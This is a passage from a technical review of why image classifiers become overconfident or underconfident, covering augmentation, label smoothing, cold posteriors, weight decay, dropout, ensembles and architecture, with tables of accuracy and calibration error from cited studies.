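| AugMix | 81.1 | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| AugMix with label smoothing | 81.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| AugMix with AutoLabel | 81.9 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Adversarial training | 71.5 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
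| Adversarial training with label smoothing | 71.7 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial training with AutoLabel | 75.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 |

RandAug and AugMix improved calibration on both clean and damaged images, as Carrell and colleagues would predict. This strong augmentation reduced the networks' overconfidence but did not make them underconfident. Label smoothing of 0.02 should lower the confidence of a network with 82% accuracy by about 1.6 points, and it lowered the ECE by 1.7 points with RandAug and by 1.9 with AugMix. If the networks had been underconfident, smoothing would have raised their ECE.

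Adversarial training is a harder test of the mismatch argument because it selects images that are difficult for the network. Networks trained this way had a worse ECE on clean photographs than ordinarily trained ones, but smoothing nearly halved their ECE, so they also seem to have been overconfident.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 2.0% with RandAug and 1.5% with AugMix. The confidence gap cannot exceed the ECE, so neither network was underconfident by more than two points on average. ConvNeXt's underconfidence of roughly nine points must therefore have another cause or require much stronger augmentation. When Qin and colleagues trained on fewer ImageNet images, both networks became much worse calibrated, as one would expect if the remaining error came from overfitting.

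These results do not rule out every version of the argument. Qin and colleagues describe only a cross-entropy loss, so their AugMix networks may have lacked the loss term that makes the outputs for different versions of an image agree. They also used one augmentation method at a time, whereas recent training recipes combine several. Still, in Bouniot and colleagues' experiment with blended images and one-hot labels, altering the images alone also did little harm to calibration on CIFAR-10.

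### Matching the label to the damage

Qin and colleagues designed AutoLabel for the opposite problem, in which a network learns high confidence from images that no longer justify it. AutoLabel groups altered images by the severity of the alteration. After each pass through the data, it applies the same alteration to held-out images and adjusts the probability t that the training label gives to the correct class:

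$$t \leftarrow t - \alpha \cdot \text{ECE} \cdot \text{sign}(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

The method gives the labelled class probability t and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, keeping t between the measured accuracy and 1. With RandAug on CIFAR-100, the step size α was 0.01, so if the ECE is 0.10 and confidence is above accuracy, t falls by 0.001 after each pass.

Every t starts at 1 and cannot rise above it, so AutoLabel has an effect only if the network is overconfident on some held-out altered images. On CIFAR-100, it cut ECE by more than half with both RandAug and AugMix, so the networks were overconfident on some held-out altered images as well as on clean ones. This is a further sign that they had fitted their altered training images too closely, instead of learning low confidence from them.

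Siedel and colleagues tested a related idea, which sets the amount of smoothing in advance. They based it on how well people or another network could classify damaged images, or on a simple formula:

$$\varepsilon(\phi) = \phi^2\,(1 - p_{\min})$$

Here φ is the strength of the alteration, from 0 to 1, and p_min is the lowest probability the correct class can have in the label. With p_min set to the probability of a correct random guess, erasing half of a CIFAR-100 image gives smoothing of about 0.25. With p_min = 0.7, the average smoothing is the usual 0.1.

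The adjusted labels helped when a training recipe used only one kind of alteration. On CIFAR-100, they raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.0% with random cropping and from 75.7% to 76.2% with Random Erasing. With TrivialAugment, the best version of the adjusted labels reached 80.4% and one-hot labels reached 80.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. When Siedel and colleagues added TrivialAugment's operations to the recipe one by one, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. On Tiny-ImageNet, the strongest label softening lowered accuracy on damaged images from 31.0% to 26.4%.

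They argue that varied distortions already regularise the network enough. They measured accuracy, not calibration, so the study gives no direct evidence of underconfidence. But it suggests that softer labels have little overfitting left to correct when a training recipe already includes many kinds of augmentation.

A benchmark for identifying people by the veins in their hands compares many more methods. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AGVBench*, tested 30 of them with seven network types on five sets of palm and finger images. On one palm dataset, a ResNet-18 had the following accuracy:

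| Augmentation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.5 |
| Rotation | 63.3 |
| Random Erasing | 62.7 |
| RandAugment | 74.9 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.4 |
| CutMix | 84.7 |
| Mixup | 95.3 |

Rotation and erasing reduced accuracy, so a change that preserves the label of an ordinary photograph can do harm when identity depends on fine patterns. Li and colleagues found that the mixing methods were generally the most accurate but often severely miscalibrated. The mixup network in the table misclassified 4.7% of images, so an ECE above 4.7% would have to include some underconfidence.

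### Cold posteriors

Another version of the claim that augmentation lowers confidence comes from research on Bayesian neural networks. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. A Bayesian network instead uses a probability distribution over all possible settings w, called the posterior:

$$P(w \mid \text{data}) \propto P(w)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

P(w) is the prior, the probability of the weights before seeing any data, which is usually higher for small weights. The product is the likelihood, the combined probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so researchers draw samples from it, usually by adding noise to the training steps, and average the samples' predictions.

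In theory, the posterior gives the best predictions if the prior and the likelihood are right. But in 2020, Wenzel and colleagues found that raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with T well below 1, made image classifiers perform much better. This is called the cold posterior effect. Raising the posterior to this power concentrates the distribution on the weights that fit best. This T applies to the distribution over weights, unlike the T in temperature scaling. At T = 0.01, each label counts as if the network had seen it 100 times.

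Researchers soon suspected that augmentation contributed to the cold posterior effect. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) recounts that the effect disappeared when the 2020 experiments were repeated without augmentation. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) argues that this happens because the standard likelihood treats a single label as weak evidence, as if labels were often wrong, and augmentation weakens that evidence further.

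In a simplified case where all sets of class probabilities are equally likely in advance, n copies of a label lead to an average probability for the labelled class of

$$\frac{1+n}{K+n}$$

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, one label gives only 0.18, while 100 copies give 0.92. (Real networks can be more confident than this, because similar images support one another.) Now suppose that the training program has M altered versions of each image and picks one at random each time. On average, each version counts as 1/M of a label. If M is 100 and the network treats the versions as unrelated images, the probability for each falls to 0.101, barely above a random guess. A cold posterior restores the lost weight.

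Kapoor and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Augmentation worsened the fit to the original training images at a wide range of temperatures, and more varied augmentation needed a colder posterior:

| Augmentation | Approximate number of versions | Best T |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical flips | 2 | 1 |
| Random crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix | far more | 0.0001 or lower |

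In the Bayesian argument, a clean photograph loses evidence only if the network does not link its augmented versions to one another. If all the versions were identical, M contributions of 1/M would add up to one full label. The mismatch argument needs the opposite condition, because there the photograph loses confidence only if the network links it to its spoiled versions.

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out the cases in between. In their simplest example, the task is to estimate an average from measurements with variance σ². Each measurement has B copies, and each copy has added noise of variance s². If the model treats every copy as an independent measurement, the temperature that corrects it exactly is

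$$T^* = \frac{s^2 + B\sigma^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With B = 150 and equal variances, T* is 75.5, so the 150 copies carry about as much information as two independent ones. The correct posterior is "hot" (T above 1) relative to one that counts every copy, but "cold" relative to one that counts each original image once, as most software does.

They then compared an ordinary ResNet-20 with one designed to be nearly insensitive to quarter turns. Adding quarter turns to the augmentation made the best posterior temperature much lower for the ordinary network but hardly changed it for the other. The second network already treats the rotated versions of an image nearly alike, so there is little evidence for a colder posterior to recover.

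Nabarro and colleagues dispute that faulty counting explains the cold posterior effect. They built models in which each image contributes exactly one label, whose probability comes from averaging the network's outputs over the altered versions. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a cold posterior still worked better in every setting but one, which averaged logits over a fixed set of eight versions and performed worst overall. The effect was largely absent without augmentation, but they suspect this is because a model without augmentation is itself the wrong model.

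Kapoor and colleagues reply that a mathematically valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, because the people who labelled the photographs did not see every altered version. This is a fair point about label noise, but Nabarro and colleagues' result still shows that counting each version as a fraction of a label cannot be the whole cause.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found that augmentation is sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary. On the full CIFAR-10 and house-number datasets, the effect was clear with augmentation and absent without it. It also appeared without augmentation when they trained on random subsets of the house numbers, and it was stronger for smaller subsets, where the prior matters more. Keeping only the training and test images on which several simulated labellers agreed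 produced it too. They concluded that the effect has no single cause.

Marek and colleagues tested whether confidence alone could replace the cold posterior. They kept T at 1 and added a prior that favours predictions that give some classes very low probabilities. With augmentation on CIFAR-10, strengthening this prior raised a ResNet-20's training accuracy from 88% to 99% and its test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as good as a cold posterior. The strongest settings worked only when sampling started from a network that already classified every training image correctly. The result supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that these networks assume too much label noise, whatever the cause.

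The debate is only indirectly relevant to the underconfident ImageNet classifiers. Most of its evidence is accuracy and test loss, and Nabarro and colleagues note that ECE is often inconsistent with both. Kapoor and colleagues showed low confidence on training images, but confidence on new images could still match or exceed accuracy.

Ordinary training also corresponds to the limit in which T approaches zero. The objective is to find the single most probable setting of the weights, however widely the posterior spreads around it. A flexible network can still be trained to give every altered training image a confidence near 1, unless the prior prevents it. The usual prior is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. Its logarithm is a penalty on the squared weights, which is the same as weight decay.

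## Weight decay, dropout and averaging several predictions

Weight decay, dropout and averaging several predictions all limit a network's confidence without changing the training images or their labels. Weight decay keeps the logits small, dropout trains the network with randomly chosen units removed, and averaging combines the outputs of models that may disagree.

### Weight decay and the size of the logits

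Weight decay adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. The decay rate λ is often 0.0001 or 0.0005. In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η, the penalty multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, so a weight shrinks towards zero unless the gradient from the training images offsets the decay.

Weight decay affects confidence most directly in the final layer, which computes the logit of class k as z_k = w_k · h, where h is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image and w_k holds the weights for class k. Halving all the final-layer weights halves the logits, as a temperature of 2 would.

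Training settles where the gain from larger logits equals the cost of the larger weights they require. Suppose a classifier already sorts two classes perfectly, and training only has to choose m, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the other. Cross-entropy alone keeps falling as m grows. With weight decay, the loss becomes

$$L(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}) + \frac{c}{2}m^2$$

where c is proportional to λ and inversely proportional to the squared length of h. The minimum lies where 1 − confidence = c × m:

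| c | Best m | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.837 |

This classifier never makes a mistake, so all three confidences are too low. c depends on h as well as λ, so the same decay rate can have a mild effect in a network with large features and a severe effect in one with small features.

A similar argument applies to any network that reaches a minimum of its training loss. Multiplying the final-layer weights W by a number β is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/β. At the minimum, a small change in β cannot lower the total loss, so the slope of the cross-entropy must cancel the slope of the penalty:

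$$\left.\frac{dL_{\text{cross-entropy}}}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=1} = -\lambda\,\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The slope is negative, so a larger β (a temperature below 1) would fit the training labels better. By the temperature test, final-layer weight decay therefore makes a network underconfident on its training images. On new images, overfitting has the opposite effect, so whether the network is underconfident depends on which effect is larger.

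Weight decay works differently in the earlier layers because most image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals to a standard size. If the weights just before such a layer shrink by half, the layer cancels the change and the logits stay the same. The gradient doubles, however, because a small change of the same size to the weights now has twice the effect on the output. Each training step is then four times as large relative to the weights, so decay in these layers acts like a higher learning rate. The final layer usually has no normalisation after it, so the size of its weights directly affects the logits.

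Guo and colleagues varied the weight decay of a 110-layer ResNet whose only other regularisation was data augmentation and batch normalisation. ECE kept falling as they increased the decay, well past the rate that gave the best accuracy, and rose slightly only at the end of the range. They suspected that such strong decay was interfering with training. A shift from overconfidence to underconfidence could also explain the rise. They also note that the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier models, which may have contributed to the overconfidence of that period.

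Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, compared the size of a ResNet's logits with their size after temperature scaling. Raising the decay rate from the usual 0.0001 to 0.001 improved calibration, but the logits were still far too large. At 0.003 and above, the decay overwhelmed the training signal and all the weights collapsed to zero. No rate they tried gave logits of the temperature-scaled size, so stronger decay reduced this network's overconfidence but did not make it underconfident.

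Penalising the size of the logits themselves worked better. On CIFAR-100, it cut a ResNet-50's average logit vector length from 43.8 to 10.6 and its ECE from 13.95% to 5.52%. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.8%.

### Underconfidence in graph neural networks

The clearest recent evidence that weight decay can cause underconfidence comes from graph neural networks. These classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. They are typically underconfident, unlike the image networks of the same period. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, attribute part of this underconfidence to weight decay in the final layer.

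One study tested two-layer versions of two standard graph neural networks, GCN and GAT, on four citation networks. The models learned from 20, 40 or 60 labelled papers per class. The usual training setup applies weight decay of 0.0005 to every layer and dropout of 0.5 or 0.6.

Each training step multiplies the final-layer weights by 1 − ηλ, and their main theorem shows that this is equivalent to applying a temperature of 1/(1 − ηλ), which is always above 1. But with their settings for Cora, one of the citation networks, the temperature for one step is only 1.0000075, and 1,000 steps would compound it to less than 1.01. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

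The balance between the loss and the penalty explains the effect better, because it does not depend on how training reaches the minimum. In a related result, Huang and colleagues prove that if the earlier layers are fixed, lowering the final-layer weight decay never makes the final-layer weights smaller overall or brings the weight vectors of different classes closer together on average.

Lowering the final-layer weight decay of GCN from 0.005 to 0.00005 moved the model from underconfidence towards higher confidence and steadily improved its calibration on all four citation networks. Changing the decay in every layer was much less effective on Cora and reduced accuracy.

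The full method adds a second step after training, which moves each node's features slightly towards the weights of its predicted class. The table gives results for GCN with 20 labelled papers per class. "Both steps" means weaker weight decay together with this adjustment.

| Dataset | Final-layer decay chosen | ECE, standard (%) | ECE, temperature scaling (%) | ECE, both steps (%) | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, both steps (%) |
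|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.0001 | 13.47 | 4.88 | 3.35 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Citeseer | 0.00045 | 12.48 | 6.41 | 3.43 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Pubmed | 0.0004 | 5.86 | 5.41 | 3.81 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| CoraFull | 0.000002 | 19.86 | 10.31 | 6.96 | 62.0 | 64.2 |

Changing the weight decay alone gave an ECE 24.3% lower than temperature scaling did, averaged over both designs and all four datasets. On CoraFull, which has 70 classes, the best decay rate was 250 times weaker than the usual one. Accuracy also rose by two points, so the usual rate had been too strong for both accuracy and calibration.

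The Citeseer result is harder to attribute to weight decay, because the chosen rate was only 10% below the usual one. If the features stay the same, that reduction can increase the final-layer weights by at most about 11%. This would raise a mean confidence of 0.59 to roughly 0.64, still below the accuracy of 0.72. The adjustment after training, or some other difference in the set-up, probably accounts for the rest.

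Huang and colleagues' experiments show that final-layer decay can make a network underconfident, but their networks learned from between 60 and 4,200 labelled nodes. ImageNet classifiers learn from over a million photographs, so the experiments do not establish that final-layer decay has made ConvNeXt, BEiT or EVA underconfident.

### Dropout and stochastic depth

At every training step, dropout switches off each unit with a fixed probability and scales up the remaining ones to compensate. Stochastic depth does the same to whole blocks of layers, in networks whose shortcut connections carry the signal past a missing block. Both are normally used only during training, and the complete network makes the predictions.

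Dropout can limit the logits because it trains the network with parts missing. If a tenth of the incomplete versions of a network misclassify a training image, larger logits increase the loss on those mistakes, and the average loss is lowest when the versions have a confidence of about 0.9. But if every version classifies the image correctly, larger logits still reduce the loss, and dropout doesn't limit them.

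Switching the parts that dropout removed back on tends to raise the network's confidence. Suppose that dropout makes the difference between two logits either 0 or 4, with equal probability. The two versions have confidences of 0.50 and 0.98, an average of 0.74. The complete network has a difference of about 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. The complete network is also usually more accurate than the incomplete versions, so the theory does not determine whether its confidence ends up above or below its accuracy.

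The available measurements also leave the direction of the effect unclear. Guo and colleagues trained their ResNet with stochastic depth, but its test loss still rose late in training, so dropping layers did not prevent that kind of overfitting. The dropout network of Pereyra and colleagues also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, found much larger effects. They trained ResNets while dropping single units, small patches, whole channels (the output of one filter) or whole blocks of layers. The table gives the ECE in percent. The last row is for an ensemble of five separately trained networks.

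| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete network | 3.20 | 4.52 | 15.7 |
| Dropping units | 1.00 | 1.60 | 9.29 |
| Dropping patches | 1.06 | 0.85 | 5.45 |
| Dropping channels | 0.86 | 0.89 | 3.64 |
| Dropping blocks of layers | 0.53 | 1.35 | 3.08 |
| Five-network ensemble | 1.09 | 1.47 | 5.00 |

But each dropout figure is for an average of 30 predictions made with different parts of the network missing. This procedure, called Monte Carlo dropout, differs from the usual practice of running the complete network once. Most of the improvement seems to come from the averaging. On CIFAR-10, single predictions with parts missing were very poorly calibrated, and ECE fell sharply as more predictions were averaged. The experiments did not test the complete network after training with dropout, so they do not show how dropout affects confidence in ordinary use.

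The kind of dropout matters because averaging helps more when the predictions differ. Neighbouring values inside an image network are usually similar, so the network loses little information when dropout removes single units. Dropping whole channels or blocks produces more varied predictions.

*Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* describes a similar effect from switching off random final-layer weights when the network makes predictions. Fewer predictions had very high confidence, but accuracy fell as more weights were switched off. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which the effect of dropout on calibration depended strongly on the dropout rate and the network's architecture and depth.

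### Why averaging lowers confidence

An ensemble averages the probabilities that its members give to each class. Let p_m(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let A be the class with the highest average. The ensemble's confidence then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(A) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_m(k)$$

where M is the number of members. The inequality holds because no member can give A a higher probability than it gives its own top class. The right-hand side is the average confidence of the members, so the ensemble can never be more confident than its members are on average.

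For example, suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 to class A, and the third assigns the remaining 0.7 to class B. The ensemble predicts A with a confidence of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.70. The members' confidences are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.83.

If all the members choose the same class, the two sides are equal. The drop in confidence therefore comes entirely from images on which the members disagree. On those images the other members can also outvote a mistaken one, which is why ensembles are usually more accurate than their members. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both move the confidence gap towards underconfidence:

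$$\text{gap}_{\text{ensemble}} \le \text{average gap}_{\text{members}} - \text{gain in accuracy}$$

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) proves that if an ensemble and each of its members have mean confidence equal to their own accuracy, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its average member. If the members are calibrated in this sense and the ensemble is more accurate than their average, it must therefore be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy.

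Experiments on CIFAR-100 confirmed this with LeNet, two DenseNets (convolutional networks in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones) and a Wide ResNet. The ensemble's best temperature was consistently lower than that of its members. Ensembles of calibrated members were underconfident for every design.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020) measured the size of the effect in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. They trained ResNets on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images without mixup, then averaged the networks' predictions with and without calibrating each network first.

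| Predictions | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 |
| Ensemble of the rescaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 |
| Ensemble with one temperature fitted after averaging | 78.4 | 3.4 |

The ensemble was 7.6 points more accurate than its members. The rescaled networks' confidence was within 2.1 points of their accuracy, so their ensemble had to be underconfident by at least 5.5 points. Its ECE was 13.2%. The original networks were overconfident, so averaging them brought confidence closer to accuracy. Early studies mostly tested overconfident networks, which helps explain why ensembles gained a reputation for good calibration.

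For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery also derive how the drop depends on the differences between members. They define a score that is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. It is the model's average squared error minus the squared error that its own probabilities imply. For members with equal weight,

$$\text{score}_{\text{ensemble}} = \text{average score}_{\text{members}} - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i - p_j)^2\right]$$

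where p_i is the probability that member i gives to one of the classes. The more the members' probabilities differ, the lower the ensemble's score.

The inequality applies to averaged probabilities. Some training methods instead average the weights from several points in training into a single network. The proof does not cover these methods, because a network with averaged weights does not generally output the average of the original networks' probabilities.

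### Ensembles of networks trained on softened labels

Mixup and label smoothing lower the confidence of each member, so averaging can push an ensemble further into underconfidence. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, tested this with WideResNet 28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared three kinds of ensemble:

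- A deep ensemble consists of four networks trained separately from different random starting weights.
- BatchEnsemble has four members that share one set of weights, which each member multiplies by a small set of factors of its own.
- Monte Carlo dropout averages 20 predictions from one network, each with different units missing.

Mixup with α = 1, the best setting tested, improved the accuracy of all three kinds of ensemble but worsened their calibration. In a CIFAR-100 comparison of a single network and a BatchEnsemble, each trained with and without mixup, only the two models trained with mixup were underconfident, and the ensemble was more underconfident than the single network.

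With mixup, BatchEnsemble had an ECE of 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and an error rate of 3.0%, so at least 3.4 points of the ECE must have come from underconfidence. On ImageNet, mixup barely changed the ECE of a BatchEnsemble of ResNet-50s, which was 2.0% without mixup and 2.1% with it.

Label smoothing had a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, the ECE of all three kinds of ensemble rose with the strength of smoothing, particularly from ε = 0.2 upwards. Wen and colleagues explain that soft labels make up for a single network's inability to represent uncertainty about its weights. An ensemble already represents this uncertainty through differences between its members' predictions, so adding soft labels lowers confidence a second time.

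AugMix, which alters images without softening their labels, did not make BatchEnsemble underconfident. BatchEnsemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 was 1.0% with AugMix and 1.8% with ordinary training. The result for deep ensembles is less clear. Their ECE on CIFAR-100 was 5.1% with AugMix and 2.1% without it, but averaging could also explain the increase, since members that begin closer to calibration have less overconfidence for averaging to remove.

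To correct the underconfidence, Wen and colleagues apply mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. They update this selection after each pass through the training data by comparing confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images. In one BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, easy classes such as cars and ships received mixup in fewer than 10% of the 250 passes, while cats and dogs received it in more than 80%.

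The table gives the results without mixup, with ordinary mixup and with the class-by-class version.

| Ensemble and dataset | Accuracy: none (%) | Accuracy: mixup (%) | Accuracy: by class (%) | ECE: none (%) | ECE: mixup (%) | ECE: by class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 2.8 | 9.7 | 2.3 |
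| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 5.2 |

For BatchEnsemble, the correction kept nearly all of mixup's accuracy gain and gave a lower ECE than training without mixup. On ImageNet, it lowered the ECE from 2.1% to 1.5%.

The correction also kept most of mixup's benefit on damaged images. On a damaged version of CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble's ECE was 12.9% without mixup, 9.3% with ordinary mixup and 9.7% with the correction.

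The correction only partly worked for deep ensembles, whose ECE remained more than twice as high as without mixup. Wen and colleagues left this problem for later work. It may be because the correction brings each separately trained network closer to calibration, but by the averaging inequality, an ensemble of calibrated networks is underconfident if it is more accurate than they are. BatchEnsemble members share most of their weights and so probably disagree less, which would leave less underconfidence to correct.

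## Architecture and pretraining, and why they are hard to separate from the training recipe

Label smoothing, mixup and weight decay are part of a model's training recipe. But the underconfident ImageNet models also differ from older ones in architecture (the kinds of layers a network has and how they connect) and in pretraining data (the data used to train them before the final task). If either of these differences lowered their confidence, a recipe with weaker regularisation would not restore it.

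### The case for architecture

The best evidence that architecture affects calibration comes from Minderer and colleagues, who measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families, each a single design in several sizes. The two best-calibrated families were ViT and MLP-Mixer, a 2021 network that uses neither convolutions nor attention. They remained the best calibrated after temperature scaling, and their calibration worsened more slowly as the test images became more corrupted.

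They then tested two other explanations, one of which was network size. Within nearly every family, larger networks were more accurate but had a higher ECE after temperature scaling, so each family had its own curve of calibration against accuracy. At any given accuracy, ViT had a lower ECE than BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on a very large labelled dataset. Changing a BiT network's size only moves it along BiT's curve, so size cannot explain the gap between the two families.

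The other was the amount of pretraining. The BiT networks were pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. The table gives the ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling for a 50-layer network and a much larger 101-layer one.

| Network | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 0.0185 | 0.0182 | 0.0185 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 0.0272 | 0.0311 | 0.0236 |

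More data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. These versions also trained for different lengths of time, so Minderer and colleagues trained further BiT networks, varying only the number of images or only the number of training steps. The number of images had no significant effect. Longer training made the networks more accurate and worse calibrated, which again moved them along the family's curve.

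Minderer and colleagues ruled out size and pretraining as explanations and suggested architecture instead, in particular the assumptions about space that convolutions build into a network, though they call this speculation. A convolutional filter looks at a small neighbourhood and treats every part of the image alike, whereas ViT and MLP-Mixer have to learn most such patterns from data.

### Why the 2021 evidence says little about underconfidence

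Most of this argument rests on ECE after temperature scaling, which removes average overconfidence or underconfidence. The paper uses scaling because differences in average confidence can hide other trends, but an explanation of underconfidence has to account for those differences. Before scaling, BiT overlapped with ViT and MLP-Mixer, and the families separated clearly only afterwards. The study therefore supports a link between architecture and the errors that remain after scaling, but gives much less support for a link between architecture and average confidence.

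The pretraining experiment has the same limit. A 50-layer BiT network could have had a best temperature of 1.2 with one dataset and 0.9 with another and still have reached an ECE near 0.0185 after scaling in both cases. Minderer and colleagues report no consistent effect on calibration more generally, but even before scaling, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Their results also show that similar architectures can differ in calibration. SimCLR and BiT are both ResNets, but SimCLR is pretrained without labels and BiT with them. At the same accuracy, SimCLR was worse calibrated. The way a network is trained can therefore affect its calibration even when the amount of data does not.

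Finally, even with size and pretraining ruled out, architecture and the training recipe both remain possible explanations for the differences between families. The families came from different publications, each with its own augmentation, regularisation and schedule. Minderer and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered the best temperature in the EfficientNet-B4 experiment, but they did not train ViT and BiT with a common recipe.

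### One architecture, several levels of confidence

A direct way to test whether architecture determines confidence is to compare networks that share a design but have different weights. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) allows this comparison because it reports mean confidence alongside accuracy, which few papers do. It tested trained ImageNet classifiers from torchvision, a public computer-vision library, on 25,000 validation photographs and averaged the results over five random selections of photographs. The table shows 13 of the 23 networks, with the confidence gap in percentage points.

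| Network | Type | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 69.8 | 72.0 | +2.2 |
| ResNet-34 | convolutional | 73.2 | 76.8 | +3.6 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 80.8 | 39.7 | −41.1 |
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 81.9 | 68.3 | −13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | convolutional | 84.2 | 71.6 | −12.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | convolutional | 85.1 | 60.2 | −24.9 |
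| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 84.0 | 65.3 | −18.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 84.4 | 71.9 | −12.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 81.0 | 75.5 | −5.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 79.6 | 78.8 | −0.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | transformer | 88.6 | 89.0 | +0.4 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 81.5 | 74.7 | −6.8 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 83.6 | 79.7 | −3.9 |

Of the 23 networks, 20 were underconfident. The exceptions were ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ViT-H/14. ViT-H/14 was the most accurate network and was almost perfectly calibrated, so greater accuracy does not necessarily lead to underconfidence.

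These figures seem to support an explanation based on architecture. The average ECE was between 15% and 17% for each of the three convolutional families (ResNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt), but 4.4% for ViT and 5.9% for Swin. The paper also cites a 2023 study of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, which found that calibration was related to a model's family but not to its accuracy or number of parameters.

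But models from the same family in a library usually share a training recipe as well as a design, and the recipe could matter a lot. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have the same kind of layers and differ in depth, yet their gaps differ by 27 points. ResNet-34 is overconfident, while ResNet-50 is extremely underconfident. Accuracy rises by 7.6 points from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50, but by only 1.1 points from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, which is twice as deep. The most likely explanation is that the library's larger ResNets were trained with a newer recipe, although the paper does not describe the recipes.

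Comparing the same designs across studies gives a clearer answer. Hekler and colleagues used weights from a different library, timm, for their ImageNet tests:

| Design | Weights from timm | Weights from torchvision |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | not underconfident | underconfident by 41.1 points |
| ViT-B/16 | not underconfident | underconfident by 5.5 points |
| Swin, base size | not underconfident | underconfident by 3.9 points |
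| ConvNeXt-B | underconfident by about 9 points | underconfident by 18.7 points |

The timm version of Swin is a variant called Swin-S3-B, so that comparison is not exact. The two versions of ViT-B/16 have almost the same accuracy, 81.8% for timm's and 81.0% for the other. The timm version had an ECE of 0.038, so its mean confidence was at most about 85.6%. If its mean confidence was at least as high as its accuracy, the two versions differ in mean confidence by 6 to 10 points. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ by at least 40 points.

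Architecture therefore does not determine whether a network is underconfident, though it may affect the size of the calibration error. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the training recipe from that of pretraining, because two sets of weights may differ in both.

Calibration rankings of architectures can also change between comparisons. MLP-Mixer was among the best-calibrated designs in 2021, but in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* an MLP-Mixer had an ECE of 10.8%, compared with 8.6% for a ResNet-50, 3.6% for a BEiT and 1.1% for a ViT. That ResNet-50 evidently has different weights from the one with a 41-point gap.

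### What the six ImageNet models have in common

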